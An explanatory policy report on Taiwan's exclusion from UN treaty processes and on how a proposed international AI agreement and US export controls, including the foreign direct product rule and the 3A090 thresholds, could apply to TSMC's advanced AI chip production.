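# Taiwan's exclusion from treaties and how an AI agreement could cover TSMC's advanced chips

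## Why Taiwan cannot sign an AI treaty

Taiwan is a self-governing democracy of about 23 million people, and factories there make most of the world's most advanced computer chips. The largest owner of these factories is the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), a foundry, which is a company that makes chips to other firms' designs. Researchers have proposed international agreements that would limit or monitor advanced AI development, partly by controlling these chips. No such agreement is in force. If states negotiated one in the usual way, Taiwan's government could not become a party, because the UN Secretary-General, who receives the ratifications of many worldwide treaties, does not accept them from Taipei. The agreement would then exclude the government with direct legal authority over the main factories.

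The difficulty goes back to the Chinese civil war. In 1949 the government of the Republic of China (ROC) lost the mainland to the Communists and moved to Taiwan, where it still governs under that name. It kept China's seat at the UN until 1971. The People's Republic of China (PRC), which has governed the mainland since 1949, claims Taiwan as its territory. It has never controlled the island, as the Congressional Research Service notes in *Taiwan and the International Community* (2025).

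### Resolution 2758 and the three readings of it

On 25 October 1971 the UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 2758, which restored "all its rights" to the PRC, recognised its government's representatives as the only legitimate representatives of China to the UN, and expelled "the representatives of Chiang Kai-shek", then the ROC's president, from the UN and its related organisations. The text does not mention Taiwan or the Republic of China by name, and it contains no sentence on sovereignty over the island or on who may speak for its people.

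All sides agree that Resolution 2758 does not name the Republic of China (ROC). *China’s Position Paper on the United Nations General Assembly Resolution 2758* (2025), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, argues that the ROC government had lost all authority to act for China in 1949, so the Assembly could not properly have used its name. In Beijing's view, the resolution settled the representation of the whole of China, including Taiwan, "once and for all". Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning repeated this on 8 September 2026 and added that China has only one seat at the UN, according to Xinhua's *Taiwan has never been a country and will never be one* (2026). Beijing reasons that because the UN admits only the representatives of states, and Taiwan is part of a state, Taiwan may take part only when that state's government approves. It applied this argument in May 2026, when the World Health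 Assembly, the governing body of the World Health Organization (WHO), declined for the tenth year in a row to invite Taiwan as an observer. The ministry's statement, published by Global Times as *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the 79th WHA’s Rejection of the Proposal* (2026), denied Taiwan any right to attend "unless given approval by the central government".

Taipei draws the opposite conclusion from the fact that UN Resolution 2758 does not mention Taiwan. Its foreign ministry said in September 2026 that the resolution neither confirmed Taiwan as part of China nor authorised the PRC to represent it, and that only Taiwan's elected government can represent its people in the UN system. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported the statement in *外交部：2758號決議未提及台灣 聯合國勿配合中國*.

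The US position is narrower than Taiwan's. The US government takes no position on sovereignty over Taiwan and does not recognise it as a state, but it objects to Beijing's use of the resolution. In April 2025 an American diplomat told the Security Council that the resolution "does not preclude Taiwan's meaningful participation in the UN system" (Taipei Times, 2025). More recent American statements have been more general. On 22 September 2026 Jakob Lengacher, a State Department spokesperson, said that US policy had not changed and that the US still supported Taiwan's meaningful participation in international organisations. 聯合新聞網's report of his interview, *美國務院中文發言人稱「對台政策沒變」 但未回應對台軍售議題*, does not mention the resolution. On 25 September, after President Trump had received Xi Jinping at the White House, the US envoy in Beijing also said that Taiwan policy was unchanged, according to Focus Taiwan's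 *U.S. Taiwan policy unchanged after Trump-Xi talks* (2026).

The history of Resolution 2758 partly supports both sides. Beijing's paper points to a rival American draft of 1971 that would have seated the PRC while keeping a seat for the ROC. The Assembly never voted on that draft because adopting Resolution 2758 had already settled the question of China's representation. This is good evidence that members did not want two Chinese delegations, but much weaker evidence that they ruled on who owns Taiwan. The legal scholar Yu-Jie Chen cites Premier Zhou Enlai's remark, four days before the vote, that if the resolution passed, "the status of Taiwan is not yet decided". Chen (2023), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, concludes that the Assembly decided only which government represents China.

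Even if every UN member adopted the American reading, an AI treaty open only to states would still be closed to Taiwan until someone with the power to decide the matter treated Taiwan as a state. The United States itself supports Taiwan's membership only in organisations that do not require statehood.

### What happens to a ratification from Taipei

A government formally accepts a treaty by sending a document called a ratification to the depositary, which has custody of the treaty. Under Article 77 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement that codifies most of the rules on treaties, the depositary receives ratifications, checks that they are in proper form and informs the other parties. It must also act impartially. When the UN Secretary-General is the depositary, his staff must first use the treaty's participation clause to determine whether the sender may join.

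Many treaties use the "Vienna formula", a clause that opens them to members of the UN or its specialised agencies (such as the WHO), parties to the Statute of the International Court of Justice, and any other state that the General Assembly invites. Taiwan falls into none of these groups, so the Secretary-General can reject its ratification without judging whether it is a state.

Other treaties are open to "all States". Disarmament agreements often use this wording, so an AI agreement plausibly could too. For these treaties, the Secretary-General has long declined to decide for himself which disputed territories count as states. He regards this as a "highly political and controversial question" outside his competence, according to a 1994 UN summary of his practice. Since an understanding of 14 December 1973, he has followed the General Assembly's practice and, where advisable, asked for its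 opinion before accepting a document. A month before that understanding, the Assembly had indicated its view on Guinea-Bissau and North Vietnam by inviting them to a conference and expressly calling them states.

The Secretariat considers that it already has instructions on Taiwan. A UN handbook from about 2003 on the final clauses of treaties cites Resolution 2758 and concludes that the Secretary-General will not accept instruments from "the Taiwan Province of China". In that resolution the General Assembly decided who represents China, but it did not state that Taiwan is part of the China so represented. The refusal follows only if Taiwan is, which is the point in dispute.

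The Secretariat has acted on this view. When one of Taiwan's diplomatic allies tried to submit Taiwan's ratification of the UN convention on discrimination against women in 2007, Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon replied that the UN considered Taiwan "for all purposes" an integral part of the PRC. The United States and other governments objected, and Ban promised that the UN would stop using the phrase "Taiwan is a part of China". The promise seems to have had little effect inside the Secretariat. Chen found the "for all purposes" wording again in a legal opinion in the UN's yearbook for 2010, along with the statement that the authorities in Taiwan "are not considered a Government".

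The Cook Islands, a self-governing territory in association with New Zealand, overcame a similar obstacle. The Secretary-General had doubted that it was independent enough to count as a state. In 1984 the World Health Assembly admitted it as a member, and he accepted that vote, along with its later admission to other agencies, as settling the question. This route worked because no country has a veto over admission to the specialised agencies. Taiwan could in principle follow the same path, but the World Health Assembly will not now admit it even as an observer.

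Negotiators could also choose a different depositary. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons names three governments as depositaries: the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union. According to the United Nations handbook, Cold War negotiators used this arrangement when they wanted universal participation but could not acknowledge certain governments. It would get around the Secretariat's refusal, but the participation clause would still be an obstacle. If China took part in the negotiations, it would have to agree to any wording that let Taiwan in.

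### Treaties and outsiders

If Taiwan cannot join a treaty, could a treaty among other states still bind it? Articles 34 to 36 of the Vienna Convention contain the basic rules. Under Article 34, a treaty creates no obligations or rights for a "third State" (a state that is not a party) without that state's consent. For example, the United States and China could not impose a duty on Japan by signing a treaty with each other unless Japan consented.

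Under Article 35, a treaty provision can create an obligation for an outsider only if the parties intend it to and the outsider expressly accepts the obligation in writing. Under Article 36, the parties must also intend to confer a right, but the outsider's assent is presumed until there is some sign to the contrary. In an AI agreement, a duty to report chip shipments would fall under Article 35, and a guarantee of continued access to chipmaking equipment would fall under Article 36.

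At first sight Article 35 looks made for Taiwan, which could send a letter accepting the chip provisions without signing the treaty. The trouble is that the drafters wrote all three articles for states, and the parties would disagree about whether Taiwan is one. The result changes with the answer:

| View of Taiwan's status | Effect on Taiwan of a treaty that China joins | Effect of Taipei's written acceptance |
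|---|---|---|
| Taiwan is a state | None without Taipei's consent (Article 34) | Binding, if the parties intended it (Article 35) |
| Taiwan is part of the PRC | The treaty extends to it as Chinese territory | None, unless Beijing authorised it |
| Taiwan is not a settled state but can make agreements | The articles do not directly apply; the general idea of consent still points to none | Possibly binding, under rules outside the Convention |

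The third row describes the way many governments deal with Taiwan in practice, and its legal status is the least certain. Article 3 of the Convention preserves the legal force of agreements between states and other "subjects of international law", but does not list those subjects.

Article 35 has a second drawback that would remain even if everyone accepted Taiwan as a state. The obligation arises only if the treaty's parties intend it, and China would probably be a party. A clause inviting a "third State" called Taiwan to accept duties would require Beijing to endorse a description it firmly rejects. Taipei can still make its own promises or conclude separate agreements with willing governments. These commitments would have a different legal basis from the treaty, and the treaty's other parties might have no right to enforce them.

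### Recognition, capacity and control

Much of the confusion about Taiwan comes from treating three separate facts as one.

Recognition is a government's decision to treat an entity as a state. Only 12 countries maintain formal diplomatic relations with Taiwan, according to *US says it opposes Chinese 'coercion', after Belize, Paraguay ministers sanctioned* (2026). Recognition by some states does not give an entity access to the UN's treaty system. The United Nations summary describes an entity that emerged from the break-up of Yugoslavia and that several states had already recognised. It could not enter the UN's Economic Commission for Europe, even in a consultative role, so it could not join the commission's agreements on vehicle standards.

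Capacity is the legal ability to make an agreement, and an entity can have it for some purposes without being a state. Under British rule, Hong Kong was a party to the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade in its own right. The Federation of Rhodesia and Nyasaland, a British territory in southern Africa, joined the international wheat agreements of 1959 and 1962 in its own name because the contracting states were willing to accept it. Taiwan similarly belongs to the World Trade Organization and some fisheries bodies, whose rules admit participants other than states, and it signs bilateral agreements through representative offices that stand in for embassies. Whether it can enter a given agreement depends largely on the agreement's wording and on who is willing to deal with Taiwan.

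Control is the actual power to make and enforce law in a territory. Taipei has control in Taiwan and Beijing does not, but Taiwan lacks general treaty standing. The UN has also dealt with the reverse case, a body that could join treaties but had no control. In 1967 the General Assembly set up a Council for Namibia as the territory's legal administrator. The Council became a party to the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea and other treaties, even though South Africa's officials continued to run the territory. The Secretary-General considered the Council's legal competence to enact laws for Namibia the essential point.

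### Why China's ratification would not reach TSMC

The Namibian case shows what to expect if China ratifies an AI agreement and declares that its signature covers Taiwan. Beijing considers Taiwan its territory, and under Article 29 of the Vienna Convention a treaty normally binds each party for all of its territory, so in Beijing's view the agreement would legally apply there. China would then be obliged to the other parties to ensure compliance at factories where it has no officials. It could not license TSMC's exports, enter its plants, demand its production records or fine it in a Taiwanese court. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs concedes that the two sides of the Taiwan Strait "are yet to be fully reunified".

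China's ratification would still bind Chinese authorities, who could regulate what Chinese companies buy from TSMC and what chipmakers on the mainland produce. But it would not affect the chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan for customers outside China, which include most of the processors used to train the largest AI models.

Claiming that China's signature covers Taiwan could also make the island's chips harder to control. Taipei denies that Beijing can represent it, so it would have a strong reason to refuse inspectors who came on the authority of that signature, even if it supported the limits they were checking. Taiwan's dealings with the WHO suggest the difficulties that could follow. Chen describes reports of an unpublished 2005 memorandum between China and the WHO's secretariat that required Beijing's approval for exchanges between Taiwan and the organisation. A chip inspectorate working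 on those terms would need Beijing's permission to visit a factory and Taipei's cooperation to enter it.

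## What TSMC makes and what an AI agreement would ask of it

How much Taiwan's missing signature would matter depends on how much of an AI chip's production happens on the island. Developers train and run large AI models on accelerators, which are processors built for the arithmetic these models need. No country makes an accelerator alone, but TSMC makes the processors for nearly all of the leading ones and packages them with their memory.

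### From design to accelerator

The American company Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). This is a draft treaty with commentary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of AI far beyond human ability. Nvidia owns no factories for these chips and sends its finished designs to TSMC to be made.

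TSMC prints many copies of the design onto a wafer, a silicon disc 300 mm across. Each copy is called a die. The work takes hundreds of steps over one to two months, according to *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Value Chain* (2021), a report by the Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, the US chipmakers' trade body. Manufacturers name each generation of the process in nanometres (nm), with smaller numbers for newer generations. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, lists 3, 4 and 5 nm as the processes for AI accelerators in data centres. All three require extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes.

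The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that feed it data quickly. Two or three companies dominate this market, led by South Korean firms. TSMC then mounts the processor and memory side by side on a shared base, using an advanced packaging method it calls CoWoS (Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate). Packaging can limit supply as much as wafers do. In October 2026, TSMC said demand for CoWoS remained strong and that it would work to provide enough capacity, as reported in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026).

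| Step | Who mainly does it | In Taiwan? |
|---|---|---|
| Processor design | Nvidia and other US companies | Little |
| Extreme ultraviolet machines | ASML, in the Netherlands | No, but TSMC's plants depend on them |
| Processor wafers | TSMC | Mostly |
| High-bandwidth memory | Two or three companies, led by South Korean firms | In part |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | Mostly |

### Where "about 90%" comes from

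News reports commonly say TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced chips. *Taiwan chipmaker TSMC explores Texas investment to expand production in the US*, an October 2026 Associated Press story carried by Boston 25 News, puts its share of the "most cutting-edge" chips at "over 90%" but doesn't define that term or give a source.

The best-known source of the figure is the 2021 report by BCG and SIA. A passage quoted by Tom's Hardware, a technology news site, puts 92% of manufacturing capacity below 10 nm in Taiwan and 8% in South Korea. The data are from 2019, the year SIA (2021) also gives for its related finding that factories outside the United States made all logic chips (chips that process data rather than store it) below 10 nm. The 92% is Taiwan's share of manufacturing capacity, not a measure of TSMC's sales or the market for AI chips.

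The two organisations later published a much lower figure for the same category. *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Varadarajan, Koch-Weser and colleagues, 2024) put Taiwan's share of capacity below 10 nm at 69% in 2022 and South Korea's at 31%. New South Korean plants, a different way of counting or both could explain the change. For the wider category of chips at 16 nm and below, the research firm TrendForce gave Taiwan 61% of the market, according to PC Gamer's *Taiwan continues to dominate the semiconductor industry*.

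| Figure | What it covers | Year |
|---|---|---|
| 92% | Capacity located in Taiwan, below 10 nm | 2019 |
| 69% | Capacity located in Taiwan, below 10 nm | 2022 |
| 61% | Taiwan's market share, 16 nm and below | 2022 |
| About 90% | TSMC's share of the advanced logic chips in AI chips | 2025 |
| Over 90% | TSMC's share of the "most cutting-edge" chips, undefined | 2026 |

The fourth row is the relevant one for an AI agreement because it covers the processors the agreement would control. Scher and colleagues give this estimate without citing data. It is plausible, since TSMC makes the processors for Nvidia and most of its rivals, but the older 92% figure should not be taken as evidence for it.

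TSMC's accounts are more recent and more exact, but they cover only its own business. In the third quarter of 2026, 8% of its wafer revenue came from the 2 nm process, 33% from 3 nm and 28% from 5 nm, according to Toyo Keizai's *半導体TSMCの売上高が予想上限を超え､10～12月期も2桁増収へ…AI需要は｢減速の兆しなし｣* (2026). High-performance computing, which includes AI accelerators and other processors, made up 68% of sales.

### Arizona

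TSMC has pledged $265 billion for plants in Arizona, including $100 billion added in July 2026. Taiwan's exclusion from treaties would not prevent an AI agreement from covering these plants, because they are on American soil. If the United States ratified the agreement, its government could license, inspect and fine a TSMC plant in Phoenix as it would any other factory in the country.

One Arizona plant already makes chips on a 4 nm process. A second, for 3 nm chips, should start production in the third quarter of 2027, and a third could follow as early as 2028, 聯合新聞網 reported after TSMC's October earnings call. The money added in July is for at least four more plants at 2 nm and below, along with advanced packaging. TSMC gave no detailed timetable and said the pace would depend on demand, according to TVN24's *Rekordowa inwestycja w USA. "Wieloletni megatrend"*. The packaging plants matter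 as much as the wafer plants because, without them, processors made in Arizona would have to go elsewhere to become accelerators, and TSMC's main packaging lines are in Taiwan.

American officials want a much larger shift. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has repeatedly said that 40% of Taiwan's chip capacity will move to the United States by 2028. A tariff deal in January 2026 included $250 billion of investment by Taiwanese companies. President Trump has claimed that the United States will have half of the world's chipmaking capacity by the end of his term.

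Taiwan's economics minister, Kung Ming-hsin, said he could not reproduce Lutnick's 40% figure no matter how he calculated it. *經長︰3大優先留台 半導體不會空洞化*, by 廖 and 鍾, reports that he expected Taiwan to have 85% of capacity for processes of 5 nm and below in 2030 and the United States 15%, with Taiwan still at about 80% in 2036. The 2030 shares add up to 100%, which leaves nothing for South Korea, so they probably describe TSMC's plants and not the world's.

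That would help to explain why Varadarajan and colleagues forecast a much larger American share, with the United States having 28% of world capacity below 10 nm in 2032 and Taiwan 47%. Their figure includes Intel and Samsung plants and older processes, and it predates the latest Arizona plans. In both forecasts, Taiwan still has the largest share into the 2030s.

TSMC is also still expanding in Taiwan, where it is building 13 of its nearly 20 new plants worldwide. According to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC sees 70% annual growth in 2nm capacity through 2028* (2026), the company expects its 2 nm capacity to grow by 70% a year from 2026 to 2028, nearly tripling in two years. The 2 nm plants now increasing production are in Hsinchu and Kaohsiung, both in Taiwan.

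### The "N-2" rule

Taiwan's government wants the newest technology to stay on the island. Under this policy, usually called "N-2", overseas plants must stay two generations behind the newest process in production in Taiwan (N).

Its legal force is less clear than the name suggests. When reporters asked Kung about an older version, "N-1", he said the government had written it to restrict investment in China. In other countries, he said, a gap with Taiwan arises in practice and regulation didn't need to require it. TSMC has an engineering reason to keep the gap, because a new process needs close cooperation between its production lines and its research teams, which are in Taiwan.

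Whether a plant complies with N-2 can also depend on how one counts generations. Arizona's second plant should begin making 3 nm chips in 2027. TSMC has made 2 nm chips in Taiwan since late 2025 and planned to have another process, A16, ready for production in the second half of 2026. The Arizona plant will be two generations behind if A16 counts as a new generation, but only one behind if A16 counts as a variant of 2 nm.

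On 16 July 2026, after TSMC announced its extra $100 billion, Taiwan's Cabinet said it would work to ensure that the company's most advanced technology remained in Taiwan (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's most advanced technology to remain in Taiwan*, 2026). The pledge concerns the newest process. It would not keep accelerator production on the island, because today's accelerators mostly use processes that TSMC already runs or plans to run abroad. In March 2026, for example, Taiwan's economics ministry approved 3 nm production at TSMC's second plant in Japan (Tseng and Shih, *Taiwan government approves TSMC's 3nm upgrade for second Japan fab*, 2026).

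### Samsung, Intel and SMIC

A 2023 study from the Hoover Institution, a research institute at Stanford University, named only TSMC, Samsung of South Korea and Intel of the United States as able to make chips below 10 nm on a commercial scale. Samsung and Intel are both under governments that can sign treaties. If an AI agreement limited only TSMC, some customers would move their orders to the other two companies.

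At present the scope for diversion looks small. Intel's packaging technology, EMIB, competes with CoWoS, and TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, has acknowledged that rivals can be competitive on cost in some cases. He maintains that CoWoS is still customers' first choice. He has an interest in saying so, but TSMC's orders support the claim. Wei told investors in October that demand was still far above what the company could supply.

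Only China's ratification would restrain SMIC, China's largest foundry, because rules on TSMC would not apply to it. The Hoover study found that, as of 2022, SMIC had generally not sold chips below 10 nm, apart from a processor for mining cryptocurrency. Scher and colleagues note that China now has an emerging domestic supply chain that produces some notable AI chips. Varadarajan and colleagues expected mainland China to have only 2% of world capacity below 10 nm in 2032, but even a small share would matter to an agreement with strict limits.

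### What a draft agreement asks of chipmakers

The most detailed text on chip production is MIRI's draft. Its authors say that the political will to adopt it does not yet exist. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban the largest AI training runs and track AI chips from the factory to the data centre. A technical body would run the system under an Executive Council, whose first two members would be the United States and China. Several provisions would change how a company like TSMC works:

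- **Production monitoring.** Oversight would start when a factory makes the processor or the high-bandwidth memory, and continue through testing, packaging and assembly. Where monitoring was impossible, the production of AI chips would stop.
- **Sales.** The technical body would track every sale of AI chips. It would normally approve sales between members and normally refuse sales to outsiders.
- **Destinations.** Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 accelerators would have to sit in a declared, monitored facility. Members would give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips.
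- **Production caps.** The Executive Council could limit the number of AI chips made each year, so that no country could build up a stock and then leave the agreement.
- **Research.** The draft restricts research that advances the manufacture of AI-relevant chips.

The research clause could be the hardest for TSMC to accept. The company plans to begin production on its next major process, A14, in 2028, and will use it to make chips for phones as well as AI. Under the draft, the technical body would decide which research to monitor and which to prohibit, and any member of the Executive Council could veto its decisions.

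The draft is less specific about order reporting. It requires monitoring of production and sale but leaves the methods to an unwritten annex. TSMC's customers, designs and quantities are among its most sensitive commercial information, so much of the negotiation would probably be about that annex.

Scher and colleagues consider production monitoring feasible because the supply chain is so narrow. They wrote in 2025 that most AI chips used versions of TSMC's 5 nm process, which probably ran in only two or three plants. That advantage may be shrinking. By the third quarter of 2026, TSMC earned more from its 3 nm process than from 5 nm and was converting some 5 nm equipment to make 3 nm chips. It is also building 3 nm plants in Taiwan, Arizona and Japan. An inspectorate designed for a few plants in one place would soon have to cover several sites under three governments.

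The draft's articles on the coalition, chip clusters and chip production contain no special provision for Taiwan. In the commentary, Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could declare itself bound by the agreement's principles and open its plants to inspection. Their model is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT): the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects Taiwan's nuclear facilities under an arrangement that also involves the United States.

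The comparison is useful but imperfect, because Taiwan's nuclear commitments began before its exclusion and a commitment on AI chips would have to begin after it. The Republic of China signed the NPT in 1968 and ratified it in 1970, while it still held China's seat at the UN. The commentary is therefore wrong to describe Taiwan as following the treaty "without having signed it".

If Taiwan made no such arrangement, the draft's rules on outsiders could hurt TSMC, the company the coalition would most need. Members would normally refuse to sell chipmaking equipment to "entities outside a Party State", which would include TSMC on the American or Taiwanese view of the island's status. ASML could then lose permission to supply TSMC's plants in Taiwan. This would give the coalition great leverage over Taipei, but could also disrupt the supply of chips for every other use.

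If Taiwan counted as Chinese territory, as China claims, equipment sales to TSMC would be sales between members, which need the consent of the whole Executive Council. Beijing could then veto new machines for factories it does not control. It could also veto the technical body's decisions, including any special arrangement with Taipei that the body proposed. The commentary's solution for Taiwan therefore depends on China's agreement, even though it requires no Taiwanese signature.

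An earlier proposal, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), set out a moratorium on dangerous AI development and likewise borrowed principles from the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Taiwan cannot join the chemical weapons treaty either, so a drafter who copies the participation clauses of such treaties will also exclude Taiwan.

### An illustration: a million accelerators

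A simple calculation shows what kind of information inspectors would need. The numbers are illustrative and do not describe any actual order.

Suppose that each accelerator uses one die of 814 square mm, the size of the processor in Nvidia's H100. A wafer 300 mm across has an area of about 70,700 square mm, enough for 87 such dies if none of it went to waste. But dies are rectangular and wafers are round, so some space at the edge is lost. A standard approximation for a wafer of diameter *d* and a die of area *S* is:

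dies per wafer ≈ πd²/4S − πd/√(2S)

With these values, the formula gives about 63 dies per wafer (87 − 23, with both terms rounded). If 80% of the dies work, each wafer yields about 50 good ones. A million accelerators would need about 20,000 wafers.

That is a small number for this industry. TSMC's second plant in Japan, which is modest by the company's standards, should be able to process 15,000 wafers a month when it opens in 2028. At full production, it could make the processors for a million accelerators in about 40 days.

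TSMC's present output is far larger. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $46.7 billion, and about 61% of wafer revenue came from the 3 and 5 nm processes. Assuming a price of $25,000 per wafer, TSMC ships roughly 380,000 of these wafers a month. The million accelerators would take up about 5% of one month's output, or about 10% if the true price were twice as high.

An inspector who knew only a plant's monthly total could easily miss an order of that size. The same production lines make phone and server processors, so an extra 20,000 wafers might reflect a popular new phone. Even a 1% error in the total for a plant making 15,000 wafers a month would be 150 wafers, enough for about 7,500 accelerators. Under MIRI's draft, no one could keep more than 16 H100s together outside a monitored facility, and a single wafer holds enough good dies for three such groups.

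Records of individual orders would remove much of this uncertainty by showing who ordered the wafers, which design TSMC printed on them and how many it shipped. Inspectors would also need the yield, the share of dies that work. A factory that reported a yield of 80% when it was really 90% could leave about 126,000 good dies from the same 20,000 wafers out of its accounts.

Inspectors could check those accounts against packaging records, because a processor must be packaged with high-bandwidth memory to become a finished accelerator of this kind. They could compare the number of working dies with the number of accelerators that leave the packaging plant, and ask where the rest went. TSMC holds both sets of records for most accelerators. To see them, a foreign government would need Taipei's cooperation, the company's consent or some legal power over TSMC that does not depend on a treaty.

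## How US export rules reach chips made in Taiwan

The United States already has legal power over TSMC without a treaty. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that writes and enforces US export rules, requires licences for some chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan, even if they never enter the United States. It does this under the foreign direct product rule, which applies US export law to goods made abroad if the manufacturer used specified US technology, software or equipment. The rule is in section 734.9 of Title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations.

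If the United States joined an AI agreement, BIS could use the same power to apply some of the agreement's limits to TSMC. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives BIS its authority, lists fulfilling "declared international obligations" among the purposes of export controls. The present rules have the narrower aim of keeping advanced computing power away from China and certain other countries, and they do not limit how many accelerators TSMC can make for American customers. Because the rules apply when a chip changes hands or crosses a border, BIS could enforce a cap on production only by refusing licences to deliver the chips.

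A chip can be subject to US export law without needing a licence. For example, TSMC can ship an Nvidia accelerator to a German company without a licence, but the chip remains subject to US law in Germany, and a later sale to China would need a licence. Whether an order needs a licence depends on how TSMC made the chip, how powerful it is, who designed and ordered it, and where it will go.

### American technology in the plant

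Section 734.9 contains several direct product rules. Paragraph (h), the advanced-computing rule, matters most for AI chips. A chip from Taiwan can meet its technology test in either of two ways:

- The chip is the direct product of listed technology or software that is itself subject to US export law. Some American software for designing chips is on the list.
- The chip comes from a plant where a "major component" is the direct product of listed US technology or software. An etching machine that an American company designed in California can count, even if the company built it in Malaysia.

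A single machine can be enough to bring a plant's chips under US export rules. A major component is any equipment essential to production, and the Bureau of Industry and Security says in its answers to exporters' questions that production includes every stage, even testing. The Bureau declines to list the equipment it considers essential, so manufacturers have to judge for themselves and bear the risk of being wrong.

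US export rules almost certainly reach the leading-edge chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) states that making such chips requires US technology, software and tools. Alongside ASML's Dutch machines, TSMC's production lines use American equipment to deposit, etch and inspect the layers on each wafer. TSMC would have to replace all of the essential American equipment and the listed software and technology before its chips fell outside the rules.

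### The performance thresholds in 3A090

Most of TSMC's output passes through American machines, including chips for phones and cars. The advanced-computing rule covers only the powerful part of that output, chiefly chips in classification 3A090 and computers that contain them. BIS measures a chip's power by its total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-and-add operations the chip can do each second. The factor of 2 is there because the multiplication and the addition count as separate operations. Bit length is the size of the numbers involved, and BIS uses whichever length gives the highest result.

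Nvidia's H100 can do about 495 trillion of these operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 495 × 16, or about 15,800. A phone processor that could do 20 trillion a second on 8-bit numbers would have a TPP of 320.

A data-centre chip falls into 3A090.a, the most tightly controlled category, if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density is at least 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by die area in square mm. The H100, whose die measures 814 square mm, has a performance density of about 19.

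The density threshold stops designers from escaping control by making smaller chips. If Nvidia cut the H100's design into four equal parts and sold each as a separate chip, each would have a TPP of about 3,950, which is below 4,800. But each chip's density would still be about 19, so all four would remain in 3A090.a. A second category, 3A090.b, covers some less powerful data-centre chips.

BIS added controls on high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor, in its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). It classifies this memory separately, as 3A090.c.

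### The customer, its parent and the destination

A different paragraph, 734.9(e), applies to companies on the Entity List, the US government's list of foreign organisations that cannot receive specified goods without a licence. BIS wrote part of this paragraph in 2020, mainly for Huawei. The part most relevant to AI chips covers companies that BIS has linked to advanced computing or supercomputers in China and marked with "footnote 4" on the list. BIS gave 13 Chinese chip developers this mark in October 2023.

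The Entity List rule and the advanced-computing rule can both apply to one order, but they work differently:

| | Advanced-computing rule, 734.9(h) | Entity List rule for footnote 4, 734.9(e)(2) |
|---|---|---|
| Technology test | Listed US technology, software or equipment | Listed US technology, software or equipment |
| Goods covered | Chips and computers above the performance thresholds | Any goods that meet the technology test |
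| Customers covered | All | Transactions that involve a footnote 4 company, or goods for its products |
| Places covered | Worldwide | Worldwide |
| A simple chip for a listed company | Outside the rule | Inside the rule |

The two rules also differ once a chip is part of a larger product. Under the advanced-computing rule, a 3A090 chip remains subject to US law inside a foreign-made board or server (National Law Review, 2026). A chip covered only by the Entity List rule does not automatically bring the larger product under US law, although the seller must check whether another rule applies.

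A 3A090 chip that is subject to US law needs a licence if it is going to China, Macau or most countries in BIS's groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, which BIS keeps for national-security, missile and arms-embargo reasons. In November 2026 BIS extended the requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because it saw a high risk that chips would be diverted from those countries. Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States can still receive chips in those five countries without a licence if the exporter files monthly reports.

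TSMC also needs a licence to supply a 3A090 chip for a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another D:5 country, even if the chip will stay in Japan. *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), by the law firm Holland & Knight, reports that BIS maintains this requirement has always covered purchases on such a company's behalf and data centres where the company is the main remote user. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, calls some of BIS's claims about earlier data-centre projects contestable.

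BIS has now added an explicit control on remote computing. Exporters need a licence if they know that a data centre will give Chinese companies, or others from D:5 countries or Macau, access to more than 12 million TPP in total. That is about 760 H100s, nearly 50 times the 16 that MIRI's draft would allow outside a monitored facility, though MIRI's limit would apply to everyone's chips and the American one applies only to computing for particular customers. The American control already applies after chips are delivered, so if a data centre in Japan later begins renting this much computing power to a Chinese company, its operator must get a US licence.

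### The foundry presumption of January 2025

All of these tests depend on TSMC knowing what it is making, and often it cannot be sure. A designer may tell the foundry that a chip is for cars when it is really part of an AI accelerator, and the contract may forbid TSMC to analyse the design file. Even with the file, working out the finished chip's performance can be hard.

In 2023 BIS told foundries to treat a product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory as a warning sign. It later concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the 3A090 thresholds. A customer could order a die just below the limit, then have another company package it into something more powerful. BIS also reported that Chinese and other buyers persistently tried to evade the rules through intermediaries and shell companies.

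The January 2025 rule therefore shifted the burden of proof. When TSMC makes a logic chip on a 16/14 nm process or below, it must presume that the chip belongs in 3A090.a and that the designer intends it for data centres. The presumption covers many ordinary chips, including those in most recent phones. Such a chip falls under the advanced-computing rule, even if its performance is far below the thresholds, unless TSMC rebuts the presumption through one of the permitted routes.

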